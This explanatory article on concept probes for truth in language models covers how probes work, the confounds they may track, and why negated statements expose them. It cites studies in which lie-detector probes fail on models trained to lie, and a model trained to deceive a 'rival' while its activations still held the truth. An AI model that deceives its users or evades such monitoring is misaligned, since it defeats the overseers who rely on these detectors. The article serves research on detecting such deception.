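# Negation, conjunction and other logical transformations as tests of what a concept probe tracks

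## What is a concept probe, and how can it learn the wrong thing?

A concept probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. The probe doesn't receive the text itself, so if it predicts the property well, the model's internal state must contain information correlated with that property. The technique began in image recognition, where Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear classifiers on the internals of two image networks (recounted in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, 2026). *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) then applied the idea to the truth of sentences.

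People want truth probes because a model can output a falsehood even when its internal state carries the correct information. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) list auditing, monitoring and after-the-fact investigation as uses for a reliable lie detector. They tested two probes and other detectors on models with up to a trillion parameters. The probes did well on models prompted to lie, but on models trained to lie, one fell to a balanced accuracy of 0.65 and the other to about 0.5, which is chance.

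A probe can also score well for the wrong reason. Training favours any feature that separates the two classes in the training data, and that feature may be a confound, which is something other than the concept that occurs with it in that data. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare this to a known failure of image classifiers. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal, and then label a cow on a beach as a camel. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception on three datasets in which truth was opposed to a suspected confound, and each probe failed on at least one dataset.

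### From a sentence to an activation

A language model first splits a sentence such as "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector using that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes these updates as additions to a running sum, the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

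An activation is the vector that the model holds at one layer for one token. OPT-6.7b, one of the two models that Azaria and Mitchell used, has 32 layers, so a sentence of ten tokens yields 320 activations of 4,096 numbers each. Anyone building a probe has to choose which of these activations to use.

Researchers usually probe the last token, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The earth is round", as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the vector for "The" can contain nothing about "round", whereas the vector for "round" can draw on the whole statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested which tokens carry the relevant information. They gave the model LLaMA-2-13B a prompt asking whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true or false. Then they overwrote single activations with those the model had computed for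 the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. Overwriting activations at the statement's last word and full stop pushed the model's answer towards "TRUE". The same happened with activations at the city's name, which probably encode which city it is, and at the very end of the prompt, which already encode the answer.

The choice of layer is less settled. Layers near the input mostly hold lower-level information about words and syntax, and the last layer mainly serves to predict the next token, so probe builders usually try several layers and often choose one near the middle.

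### From an activation to a verdict

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w·x + b)

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An output above 0.5 usually counts as "true". The weights w define a direction in activation space, and the output depends only on how far x lies along it. If true and false statements separate along such a direction, researchers call it a truth direction.

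Probes differ in how they compute w. Logistic regression searches for the w and b that make the labels of the training statements as probable as possible. A mass-mean probe directly sets w = μ⁺ − μ⁻, where μ⁺ is the average activation of the true statements and μ⁻ is the average activation of the false ones.

Marks and Tegmark proposed the mass-mean probe because logistic regression can miss the direction along which a model represents truth. Suppose the model represents an unrelated feature along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference, which helps it classify the training data but gives a worse estimate of the truth direction. The difference of means does not tilt, provided the other feature varies independently of truth. (The tilt is useful for test data from the same distribution as the training data, so there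 they restore it by computing σ(wᵀΣ⁻¹x), where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class.) If a feature correlates with truth in the training data, it also shifts the two averages apart, so a mass-mean probe absorbs the confound just as logistic regression can.

A small neural network passes x through a few layers of its own before the final σ, so it can draw a curved boundary between true and false and has no single direction w. The extra flexibility gives it more ways to fit the concept, or to fit something else.

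### Reading the scores

Accuracy is the share of statements that a probe labels correctly. With equal numbers of true and false statements, guessing gives 50% on average. Accuracy depends on the cut-off between scores labelled true and scores labelled false, so a probe that ranks statements well can still have low accuracy if the cut-off is badly placed. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, is the probability that the probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, it labels two of the four correctly, so its accuracy is 50%. It ranks the true statement higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75.

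An AUROC of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. A probe that scores 0.05 ranks nearly every false statement above nearly every true one, so it must be using information closely tied to truth. Reversing its output gives 0.95, and in general turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. A score far below 0.5 strongly suggests that the probe follows a feature whose relation to truth flipped between training and test.

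*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a model trained by reward to report a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) correctly to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". A truth probe fitted only on ally conversations scored 0.006 on rival ones. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations, so the model had not erased the truth when deceiving the rival. In the ally conversations, the true bit always matched the answer the task called for, so the first probe could have learned to track either one.

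### Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 short statements on six topics, about half of them true. For five topics, they started from a table of facts. They made true statements by pairing an entry with one of its own properties, and false statements by taking the value of that property from another row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. For the sixth topic, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for the opposite of each, and checked the results by hand.

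Their probe was a neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units that took the activation at the final word as input. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, repeating this with each topic as the test. The accuracies below come from the best of the five layers they tried in each model.

| Held-out topic | Statements | A true example | Accuracy, OPT-6.7b | Accuracy, LLAMA2-7b |
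|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 1,458 | Oranjestad is a city in Aruba | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 876 | Grace Hopper invented the COBOL programming language | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 930 | The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1 | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 1,008 | The llama has a diet of herbivore | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 1,200 | Meta Platforms has headquarters in United States | 81% | 87% |
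| Scientific facts | 612 | Comets are icy celestial objects that orbit the sun | 68% | 83% |

The averages were 71% and 83%. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

Two checks suggest that probes like these do find structure in the model. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the true and false labels at random, the network fitted only 62.5% of its training statements, against 86.4% with the real labels, so it was not just memorising. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. These probes had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, while all four kinds reached 1.0 on the trained model. The structure therefore comes from the model's training, but neither check can show whether it represents truth.

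Azaria and Mitchell tested their probe on a held-out topic, arguing that a probe tested on an unfamiliar topic has to extract the model's "internal belief". This design rules out some shortcuts, such as memorising which countries appear in true sentences. But a new topic changes only the vocabulary. Nearly all the statements in all six topics were affirmative, and most followed a fixed pattern. In five topics, the false statements also came from the same swap between rows. Any feature that correlated with truth because of the sentence form or the swap also correlated with it in the held-out topic, so a probe that tracked that feature would have passed the test as easily as one that tracked truth.

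### Confounds for truth

The most obvious thing a probe might track instead of truth is how probable the text is. A language model is trained to predict what comes next, and "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" is more likely than the same sentence ending in "Norway". Azaria and Mitchell replied that a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", but their probe scored the two sentences 0.03 and 0.62. This is evidence that the probe doesn't read raw sentence probability, but it counts for less on sentences that follow one pattern, where length and wording hardly vary. They also granted that probability may indicate which of two similar sentences is true. On Marks and Tegmark's own patterned statements, truth correlated with LLaMA-2-70B's log probabilities at 0.85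 for the locations of cities and at 0.95 for Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that made no factual claims, to distinguish passages ending in the most likely next token from passages ending in the hundredth most likely. These probes accurately separated true translations from false ones, even though they had never been given truth labels.

Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper already contained some evidence pointing the same way. They had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual statements, always choosing the most probable next word, so that even the false ones were plausible to the model. About half were true. The probe classified roughly 70% of them as true, and at the 28th layer its accuracy was 64%, though its AUROC was 0.76. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%. Azaria and Mitchell conceded that the probe might be classifying any plausible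 sentence as true. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) reports similarly weak results for the method on another set of model-written statements, where a better cut-off helped little.

A narrower version of the same worry is that a probe might track how closely two words are associated. In Marks and Tegmark's example, a model might represent that "Beijing" and "China" belong together without representing that a sentence about them is true. The swap between table rows made association match truth almost perfectly, because true statements paired an entry with its own property and false ones paired it with another entry's.

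Common belief is a harder confound to remove because it comes from the labelling. Researchers need statements whose truth they can settle beyond dispute, and those tend to be statements that most people accept. Where labels follow belief rather than truth, a probe that tracks belief will outscore one that tracks truth. For example, Levinstein and Herrmann found that the scientific-facts set includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is widely believed but not clearly true. They also list similar properties that a probe could track, such as "true and can be easily verified online" and "believed by most Westerners".

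*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) uses answers that models write freely, whose length and phrasing can indicate which ones are correct. A probe trained on such answers could learn those features instead of correctness.

The first property on Levinstein and Herrmann's list, "true and contains no negation", looks contrived. But on a dataset with almost no negated sentences, it agrees with truth nearly everywhere, so high accuracy doesn't show which of the two a probe tracks. Only two of the extra examples that Azaria and Mitchell published contain a negation, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, and the probe correctly gave them low scores, but a probe that rejected every negated sentence would have done the same. Telling the two properties apart requires negated sentences that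 are true. When Levinstein and Herrmann supplied some, most of their probes did worse than chance.

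## How does negating or combining statements expose a confound?

Inserting "not" into a statement reverses its truth value but leaves the other words in place. A confound that depends on those words, such as how closely "Paris" and "France" are associated, stays the same, so negation separates it from truth.

| Statement | Is it true? | Are the city and the country closely associated? | Does it contain "not"? |
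|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No | Yes |

Association matches truth in both affirmative rows and in neither negated row. A probe that learned association from affirmative statements would score perfectly on them but would wrongly rank "Paris is not in France" above "Paris is not in Japan". The word "not" doesn't predict truth here, because half of the statements with it are true, as are half of those without it.

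Other logical transformations work the same way. "It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Tokyo is in Peru" contains one closely associated pair but is false, so a probe that responds to any such pair would misclassify it. The experimenter only needs a transformation that changes the relation between truth and the suspected confound in a known way. If the confound changes along with truth, the test can't detect it. For example, negation doesn't separate truth from common belief, because most people also believe that Paris is not in Japan. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limit in their own datasets.

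In the table, truth is the XOR of the other two columns: a statement is true when it has either a close association or a "not", but not both. A linear probe can't compute an XOR from its two inputs. Suppose the activations held only association and the presence of "not", each as a 0 or a 1. A linear probe would multiply them by weights u and v, add a constant b, and classify the statement as true if the total was positive. The two true statements require u + b > 0 and v + b > 0, so u + v + 2b > 0. The two false ones require b < 0 and u + v + b < 0, so u + v + 2b < 0. No choice of u, v and b satisfies both. If a linear probe gets all four kinds of statement right, the model must already have combined the association with the negation in some way. A small neural network's success is weaker evidence, because a network trained on both polarities can compute the XOR itself.

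### Reading the score on negated statements

In the usual version of the test, the experimenter trains a probe on affirmative statements and computes its AUROC on negated ones. Suppose the probe's score is a·t + c·s, where t is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for a close association and −1 for a weak one. Among affirmative statements, s equals t, so the score is (a + c)·t. Among negated statements, s equals −t, so the score is (a − c)·t. The experimenter needs the negated statements to learn about a − c, because the training data depend only on a + c.

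For example, one probe might have a = 2 and c = 1 and another a = 1 and c = 2, with normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 added to their scores. Both would have an AUROC above 0.999 on affirmative statements. On negated statements, the first would have an AUROC of 0.92 and the second 0.08.

An AUROC near 1 on negated statements therefore suggests that the probe mostly follows truth, or something else that negation reverses in the same way. The probe may still respond to association, but less strongly. Brain-imaging researchers similarly train a decoder in one context and test it in another. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* reports that this method can produce false positives, where a decoder beats chance in the new context even though the brain's representation depends on context. The risk is greatest when the threshold for success is low. Bao and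 colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation across negation. In the example above, a probe with a = 1.1 and c = 1 would pass with a score of about 0.56, and one of their probes reached 0.58 on a model with random weights.

Scores near 0.5 are harder to interpret. The probe may follow a feature unrelated to the truth of negated statements. For example, "true and contains no negation", the property from Levinstein and Herrmann's list, is absent from every negated statement and so can't rank them. The probe may also track both truth and association, with effects that cancel out on negated statements. Or the model may not have computed the truth of the negated statement at that layer, so no probe could find it there. Training a new linear probe on both affirmative and negated statements helps to distinguish these cases. If it succeeds on new facts, the information was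 there and the original probe missed it.

A score near 0 is more informative, because on a reasonably large test set neither a lack of information nor a general bias against negated statements can produce it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) explains why bias can't, using signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge orders the cases from how readily the judge gives one answer. A bias against calling negated statements true lowers all their scores alike and leaves their order unchanged. Laubrock trained probes on affirmative statements about cities, using the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 (the models before the further training that turns them into assistants). On negated statements, the probes' results correspond to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16. Laubrock concluded that the probes' directions encoded whether city and country belong together, regardless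 of negation.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found AUROCs near 0 in some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and inferred that the probes there mainly capture sentence polarity. This wording is too loose, because a probe that followed polarity alone would give every negated statement the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC near 0 requires a feature whose relation to truth depends on polarity, such as association, and the direction they measured is of this kind.

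Experimental mistakes can also produce an inversion. If the experimenter forgets to reverse the labels after inserting "not", a perfect truth probe will score 0. Memorisation is a subtler possible cause. Bao and colleagues tested their probes on negations of the facts used in training, so that a failure couldn't come from unfamiliar facts. But a probe that had memorised "Paris" with "France" as a true combination would also classify "Paris is not in France" as true. Testing on negations of new facts rules out this explanation.

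### Marks and Tegmark's datasets

Much of the research on negation uses the datasets that Marks and Tegmark built for *The Geometry of Truth*. Each follows a fixed template, and several come in pairs that reverse each other. The last column of the table gives any correlation Marks and Tegmark report between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it.

| Dataset | Template | Size | Correlation of truth with log probability |
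|---|---|---|---|
| cities | The city of [city] is in [country] | 1,496 | 0.85 |
| neg_cities | The city of [city] is not in [country] | 1,496 | −0.63 |
| sp_en_trans | The Spanish word "[word]" means "[English word]" | 354 | 0.95 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | The Spanish word "[word]" does not mean "[English word]" | 354 | −0.89 |
| larger_than | [Number] is larger than [number] | 1,980 | – |
| smaller_than | [Number] is smaller than [number] | 1,980 | – |
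| likely | Text with no factual claim and a likely or unlikely last token | 10,000 | – |

Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false statement about which country a city is in, using cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants. They drew the countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each country occurred in the true ones. China has many large cities, so if they had drawn every country equally often, most statements ending in "China" would have been true and a probe could have learned to look for that word. For the translation statements, Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed words with more than one reasonable translation. Marks and Tegmark also joined city statements with "and" or "or", choosing whether each half was true independently of the other.

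The number datasets compare numerals from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten. Replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the truth value of a comparison without using "not". If a probe also inverts on this pair, the reason can't be unfamiliarity with the word "not".

The correlations show that negation also separates truth from text probability, which are otherwise closely linked. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Negation reverses the correlation less completely for cities than for translations. If log probabilities were normally distributed with equal variance for true and false statements, a probe that tracked only probability would have an AUROC of about 0.13 on neg_cities and below 0.01 on neg_sp_en_trans.

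The negation test can be checked on the probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on the likely dataset, which learned text probability rather than truth. These probes were accurate on the affirmative translations but did worse than chance on the negated datasets, where truth and probability are opposed, so the test can detect a probe that tracks probability.

### Balance, splits and scoring

A good test dataset has equal numbers of statements in all four cells of the Paris table. If most of the negated statements were false, a probe could do well by treating "not" as a sign of falsehood. Adding the negation of every statement to a balanced affirmative dataset fills the cells equally. von Klinski and colleagues fill all four cells in the training data for their probe, with statements that the city of Krasnodar is or is not in Russia, and that it is or is not in South Africa.

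Balancing the whole dataset is not enough, because splitting it into training and test sets can unbalance each one. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) show this in *The Same Analysis Approach* with a small example from brain imaging. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. Suppose the condition has no effect on the measurement, which is always 10 on the first trial of each run and 20 on the second. Both conditions then average 15, so trial order seems harmless.

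If we hold out one run in which A came first and train a classifier on the other three, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the training runs, so the classifier learns that higher values mean A. In the held-out run, A is 10 and B is 20, and the classifier gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so its accuracy is 0%, rather than the 50% expected when A and B don't differ. Holding out two runs at a time, one in each order, brings the accuracy to 50%.

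The same error can occur with cities and neg_cities. In one experiment, logistic regression probes were trained on activations from a copy of LLaMA-2-13B with shuffled weights, where a truth probe should have found nothing. After training on a random 80% of the pooled statements, the probes had accuracies below 50% on the remaining 20%. The random split had probably made the training and test statements dependent. If they had been independent, then, as one objection to the result held, a probe trained on pure noise should have done no worse than always guessing the more common class. About half of all the statements ending in "India" are true, so if those in the training set happen to be mostly true, those in the test set must be mostly false. A probe with 5,120 weights and about 2,400 training statements can easily learn this chance imbalance, and it then errs systematically on the test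 set.

Keeping each statement in the same portion as its negation solves this. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" contain the same city and country but have opposite truth values, so each name appears equally often in true and false statements within each portion. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) follows this rule by assigning each combination of subject and object to a single portion. Laubrock instead keeps the true and the false statement about each city together. This stops a probe from using what it learned about a city in training when it is tested, but it doesn't balance the countries. Keeping all four statements from the Paris table together does both.

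Görgen and colleagues also propose checking for such errors before collecting any data by running the whole analysis on a variable that should have no effect. In their example, using the trial number alone gives 0% accuracy, which reveals the fault. For a truth probe, the experimenter could replace the activations with a code for the country's name. Accuracy far from 50% would point to a problem with the split.

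If a model doesn't process negation, a probe's failure on negated statements shows a limit of the model, not of the probe. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found evidence that language models have working mechanisms for negation. It also found that activations for affirmative and negated prompts separate roughly along one direction, though this separation alone shows only that the activations reflect the presence of "not".

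Asking the model whether each negated statement is true can be misleading. When Laubrock did this, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, and Apertus gave "True" a relatively higher probability for the false statements than for the true ones. Yet probes trained on the activations for these negated statements classified them perfectly, which Laubrock took to show that the models had combined the fact with the negation. The evidence doesn't quite support this, because among negated statements alone, a weak association always goes with truth, so a probe could succeed by treating weak association as a sign of truth. A linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements and tested on new facts can't succeed this way, because of the XOR argument above.

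Finally, scoring affirmative and negated statements separately can hide a fault that appears when each statement is compared with its own negation. Suppose a probe gives these scores:

| | in France | in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is … | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Paris is not … | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Within each row the true statement has the higher score, so the AUROC is 1 for both polarities. But the probe scores "Paris is in Japan" higher than "Paris is not in Japan", because "not" lowers the score of every negated statement. Exactly one statement in a contrast pair (a statement and its negation) must be true, and this probe gives the true one the higher score in only one of the two pairs. A probe that tracks association instead gives both members of the France pair high scores and both members of the Japan pair low ones, although the two probabilities in a contrast pair should add up to 1.

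Pairing statements also affects the margin of error, since two statements about the same city aren't independent evidence. Laubrock therefore resamples whole pairs when calculating confidence intervals, treating the 1,496 statements in neg_cities as 748 independent observations.

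## Do probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones?

Most probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones in the experiment that started the discussion. In June 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a larger model and tested them on statements containing "not". Five of the six accuracies were below 50%.

They had a philosophical reason for choosing negation. In standard theories of belief, a person who has a degree of belief in a proposition also has one in its negation, so a probe that reads a model's beliefs should handle negations too.

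### The rebuilt probes

Levinstein and Herrmann used LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta with 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. They used Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network as the probe and read the activation at each statement's last word. They trained separate probes on layers 52, 56 and 60, because they thought a model was more likely to evaluate whether a statement was true after it had processed words and syntax. For each dataset and layer, they trained ten probes and kept the most accurate.

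They also added Capitals, a dataset of 10,000 statements, to the original six. Accuracy on affirmative statements about a topic left out of training ranged from 69% to 97%. It was highest on Capitals, which overlaps heavily with Cities, so the training data for those probes already included some of the test material.

Levinstein and Herrmann negated statements from two of the original datasets to create NegFacts and NegCompanies. In NegFacts, for example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." NegCompanies contains 550 statements about companies. About half the statements in each dataset are true.

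They trained affirmative-only probes on every affirmative dataset except the one that the test statements came from. They trained mixed probes on all seven affirmative datasets plus the negated statements from the other topic. For example, a mixed probe tested on NegFacts had been trained on "The earth orbits the sun" and on all of NegCompanies.

| Test statements | Training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
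|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Affirmative only | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| NegFacts | Affirmative only | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| NegFacts | Mixed | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | Affirmative only | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| NegCompanies | Affirmative only | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| NegCompanies | Mixed | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

An unfamiliar topic can't explain the low scores. The affirmative-only probes weren't trained on science, yet they classified more than 80% of the affirmative science statements correctly.

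### What accuracy below 50% implies

A badly placed cut-off can't explain the scores either, because labelling the statements all true or all false would give about 50%. A probe with 37.3% accuracy labels false statements "true" about 25 percentage points more often than it does true statements.

The NegFacts scores therefore suggest that the probes track a feature such as word association rather than "true and contains no negation", which would also give about 50%. The training data strongly favored association. About two thirds of the statements came from Capitals, and much of that dataset overlaps with Cities, where a false statement pairs a city with the wrong country.

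But the inversion is only partial. If "not" had no effect on a probe's output, each statement would get the same label as its negation, and accuracy on NegFacts would be about 18% (100% minus 82%). The scores lie roughly midway between that and chance. The probes may have responded to truth as well as to association, or "not" may have pushed most of the outputs to the same side of the cut-off, which would pull accuracy towards 50% regardless of how the probes ranked true and false statements. AUROC would help to distinguish these explanations, but Levinstein and Herrmann reported only accuracy for the negated statements.

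The evidence for an inversion is also weaker for companies than for science. On 550 statements, guessing gives accuracies with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The 43.1% score is more than three standard deviations below 50%, but 46.0% is slightly less than two below, and a small imbalance between true and false statements could account for it. At the last layer, the probe did somewhat better than chance. The NegFacts scores are much harder to attribute to luck. Even if NegFacts had only 200 statements (the affirmative dataset has 612), 37.3% would be more than three standard deviations below 50%. The results from the three layers aren't independent, though, because they come from the same statements and model.

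Levinstein and Herrmann kept the best of ten probes, but this doesn't explain the low scores. If they selected the probes by their accuracy on the negated statements, the average probe did even worse than the table shows.

### What the mixed training adds

The probes trained on affirmative statements may have failed on negated ones because their training data contained hardly any negation. A neural network can behave erratically on inputs unlike any in its training data, so these probes might have done better if they had been trained on more negated statements.

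The mixed probes, which had seen the word "not" in training, did better. All six of their accuracies are above 50%, although one, 52.6%, is within the range of chance. The best, 62.9%, is still well below the 76.6% that an affirmative-only probe reached on the affirmative company statements at the same layer, even though the mixed probes had also trained on the affirmative version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann treated this continued weakness as their main evidence that the original probes had not found a representation of truth.

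This result is weaker evidence than it looks because the mixed training data contained few negations. The seven affirmative datasets have 16,084 statements, so the 550 from NegCompanies make up about 3% of the total. A probe could get every negation wrong and still fit 97% of its training data, so training did little to penalize a feature that worked only for affirmative statements.

Training on the affirmative versions may even have done some harm, if the probes memorised those statements and gave their negations the same labels. The effect is probably small, since Azaria and Mitchell's network memorised little when they shuffled its labels. Still, adding the negated company statements without the affirmative scientific facts would have been a cleaner test of whether familiarity with "not" helps. (Memorising the test facts can't explain the inversion in the affirmative-only probes, which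 had not trained on them.)

### Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes were probably learning a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not "in even mildly more general contexts". The result on NegFacts is worse than that, since the feature seems to correlate with falsehood there. They granted that training on more negated examples would probably produce better probes. Their wider pessimism about lie detectors also rests on the poor results of CCS, which trains a probe without labels, and on conceptual arguments that no dataset people can label will separate truth from all other properties.

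They defended the possibility that language models have beliefs, because tracking the truth could help a model predict text, and called whether models do have them a largely empirical question. They did not conclude that LLaMA 30B has no representation of truth. Their experiment is evidence about what this way of training a probe finds. To show that the model lacked the information, they would have needed to find that probes trained on plenty of both affirmative and negated statements failed too.

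Levinstein and Herrmann's final version was published online in 2024 and in the July 2025 issue of *Philosophical Studies*. They first discuss whether language models have beliefs and then turn to the probes, reversing the preprint's order. They still conclude in the abstract that the methods fail to generalise "in very basic ways". They kept their notes on the choice of token, the reason for testing negation and the imperfect statements in the scientific-facts dataset, and added a note, crediting Daniel Filan, that corrects a detail of the CCS experiment.

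### Were the statements too confusing?

Marks and Tegmark called the statements used by Azaria and Mitchell and by Levinstein and Herrmann "confusing", and built their own datasets from simple, uncontroversial claims. They took the companies dataset from Levinstein and Herrmann's repository but used it only as a harder test, alongside other datasets whose statements are sometimes ambiguous or malformed. One statement labelled false in the companies dataset is "Exxon Mobil engages in the provision of banking and financial services". A reader can guess the intended label, but a large company may well provide some financial services.

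Mislabeled statements can lower a probe's accuracy, but they can't easily produce the gap between affirmative and negated statements. If "Humans have five senses" has the wrong label, so does its negation. If a probe tracked truth perfectly and scored 82% on Facts only because 18% of the labels were wrong, it should also score about 82% on NegFacts, unless Levinstein and Herrmann happened to negate a selection with unusually many mislabeled statements.

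Marks and Tegmark later found the same conflict in their own data, which used clearly worded statements. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true statements about cities was roughly opposite for affirmative and negated statements. The failure can therefore occur even when the wording is clear.

### Was it the probe or the model?

Levinstein and Herrmann tested only one kind of supervised probe, a small neural network, on one model, which is now old. A linear probe might have generalised better because it has fewer ways to fit the training data. Bao and colleagues tested this by training three kinds of linear probe and a neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's on eight Llama models. For each of six topics, they trained the probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations. On the weakest models, the probes failed on every topic. On the more capable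 models, the choice of probe made almost no difference, and the probes passed on most topics, though any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a pass, which is a lenient standard.

Bao and colleagues concluded that the inconsistency comes from the model, not the probing technique. Their results make it unlikely that using a neural network as the probe caused the inconsistency, but they don't show that the weaker models lack a consistent representation of truth. A probe trained only on affirmative statements may track association because that feature is more prominent in the activations, and so miss a truth direction that is also there. Levinstein and Herrmann also attributed the problem more to the training data than to the type of probe, so the two papers disagree less than Bao and colleagues suggest.

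It is also unclear whether LLaMA 30B was too weak for the test. It has more than twice as many parameters as Llama-2-13B, on which Bao and colleagues' probes passed on four of the six topics. Levinstein and Herrmann didn't report whether LLaMA 30B itself could tell true negated statements from false ones. Even poor answers would not have shown that it was too weak, because the answers of OLMo 2 and Apertus were much less accurate than Laubrock's probes. However, the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged the same negated statements perfectly.

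### Did they read the wrong activations?

The three layers Levinstein and Herrmann probed are all in the last seventh of the model. Since the final layers mainly prepare the prediction of the next token, a middle layer might have given a cleaner representation of truth. Training a probe at every layer can test this. Poulis and colleagues did so in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found the inversion in layers 4 to 10 of 32. By the middle layers, probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities were opposed in early layers and aligned in later ones.

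If LLaMA 30B followed the same pattern, the test should have been easier to pass at late layers, so the use of late layers is unlikely to fully explain the failure. The affirmative-only scores tend to rise towards the end of the model, but the table covers too narrow a range of layers to show what happened earlier. A probe at layer 30 might have passed or inverted more strongly.

The choice of token may also matter. Marks and Tegmark mostly used activations at the full stop. They noticed that activations at the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann found little difference between the two positions in initial tests, but they didn't say whether those tests included negated statements.

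None of these later papers repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, so the cause of that model's scores remains uncertain. The same failure occurred with clean statements, linear probes and other models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) still lists Levinstein and Herrmann's result among the reasons researchers dispute how general truth directions are. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler started from this result and looked for its cause in the geometry of the activations.

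## Why do negated statements separate along a different direction?

Marks and Tegmark explain the different directions with two features. One, f⁺, correlates with truth in both affirmative and negated statements. The other, f⁻, correlates with truth in affirmative statements but with falsehood in negated ones, so the direction from false to true statements can differ between the two sets. For statements about cities and their negations, f⁺ might be truth itself, and f⁻ the close association between a city and its country.

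The positions of true and false statements then depend on how strongly the model represents each feature. Marks and Tegmark examined this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. They plotted pairs of opposed datasets along these directions and found three different patterns in the LLaMA-2 models.

| Axes of the two datasets | Stronger feature | Where Marks and Tegmark saw it |
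|---|---|---|
| Opposed | f⁻ | larger_than and smaller_than in LLaMA-2-13B; cities and neg_cities in its early layers |
| Perpendicular | Neither | cities and neg_cities at layer 12 of LLaMA-2-13B |
| Aligned | f⁺ | larger_than and smaller_than in LLaMA-2-70B; cities and neg_cities in later layers of LLaMA-2-13B |

The number datasets show that f⁻ need not be word association. In those datasets, f⁻ is more likely to be whether the first number is larger, which makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. In the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, the same statements grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". Marks and Tegmark inferred that larger models, and perhaps later layers within a model, represent more abstract features.

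These plots show only the directions with the most variation. When the axes look opposed, there may still be a weaker truth direction that the plots don't show, and a probe might find it. Checking this requires estimating both directions.

### One equation for both polarities

Bürger and colleagues describe the activation a of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

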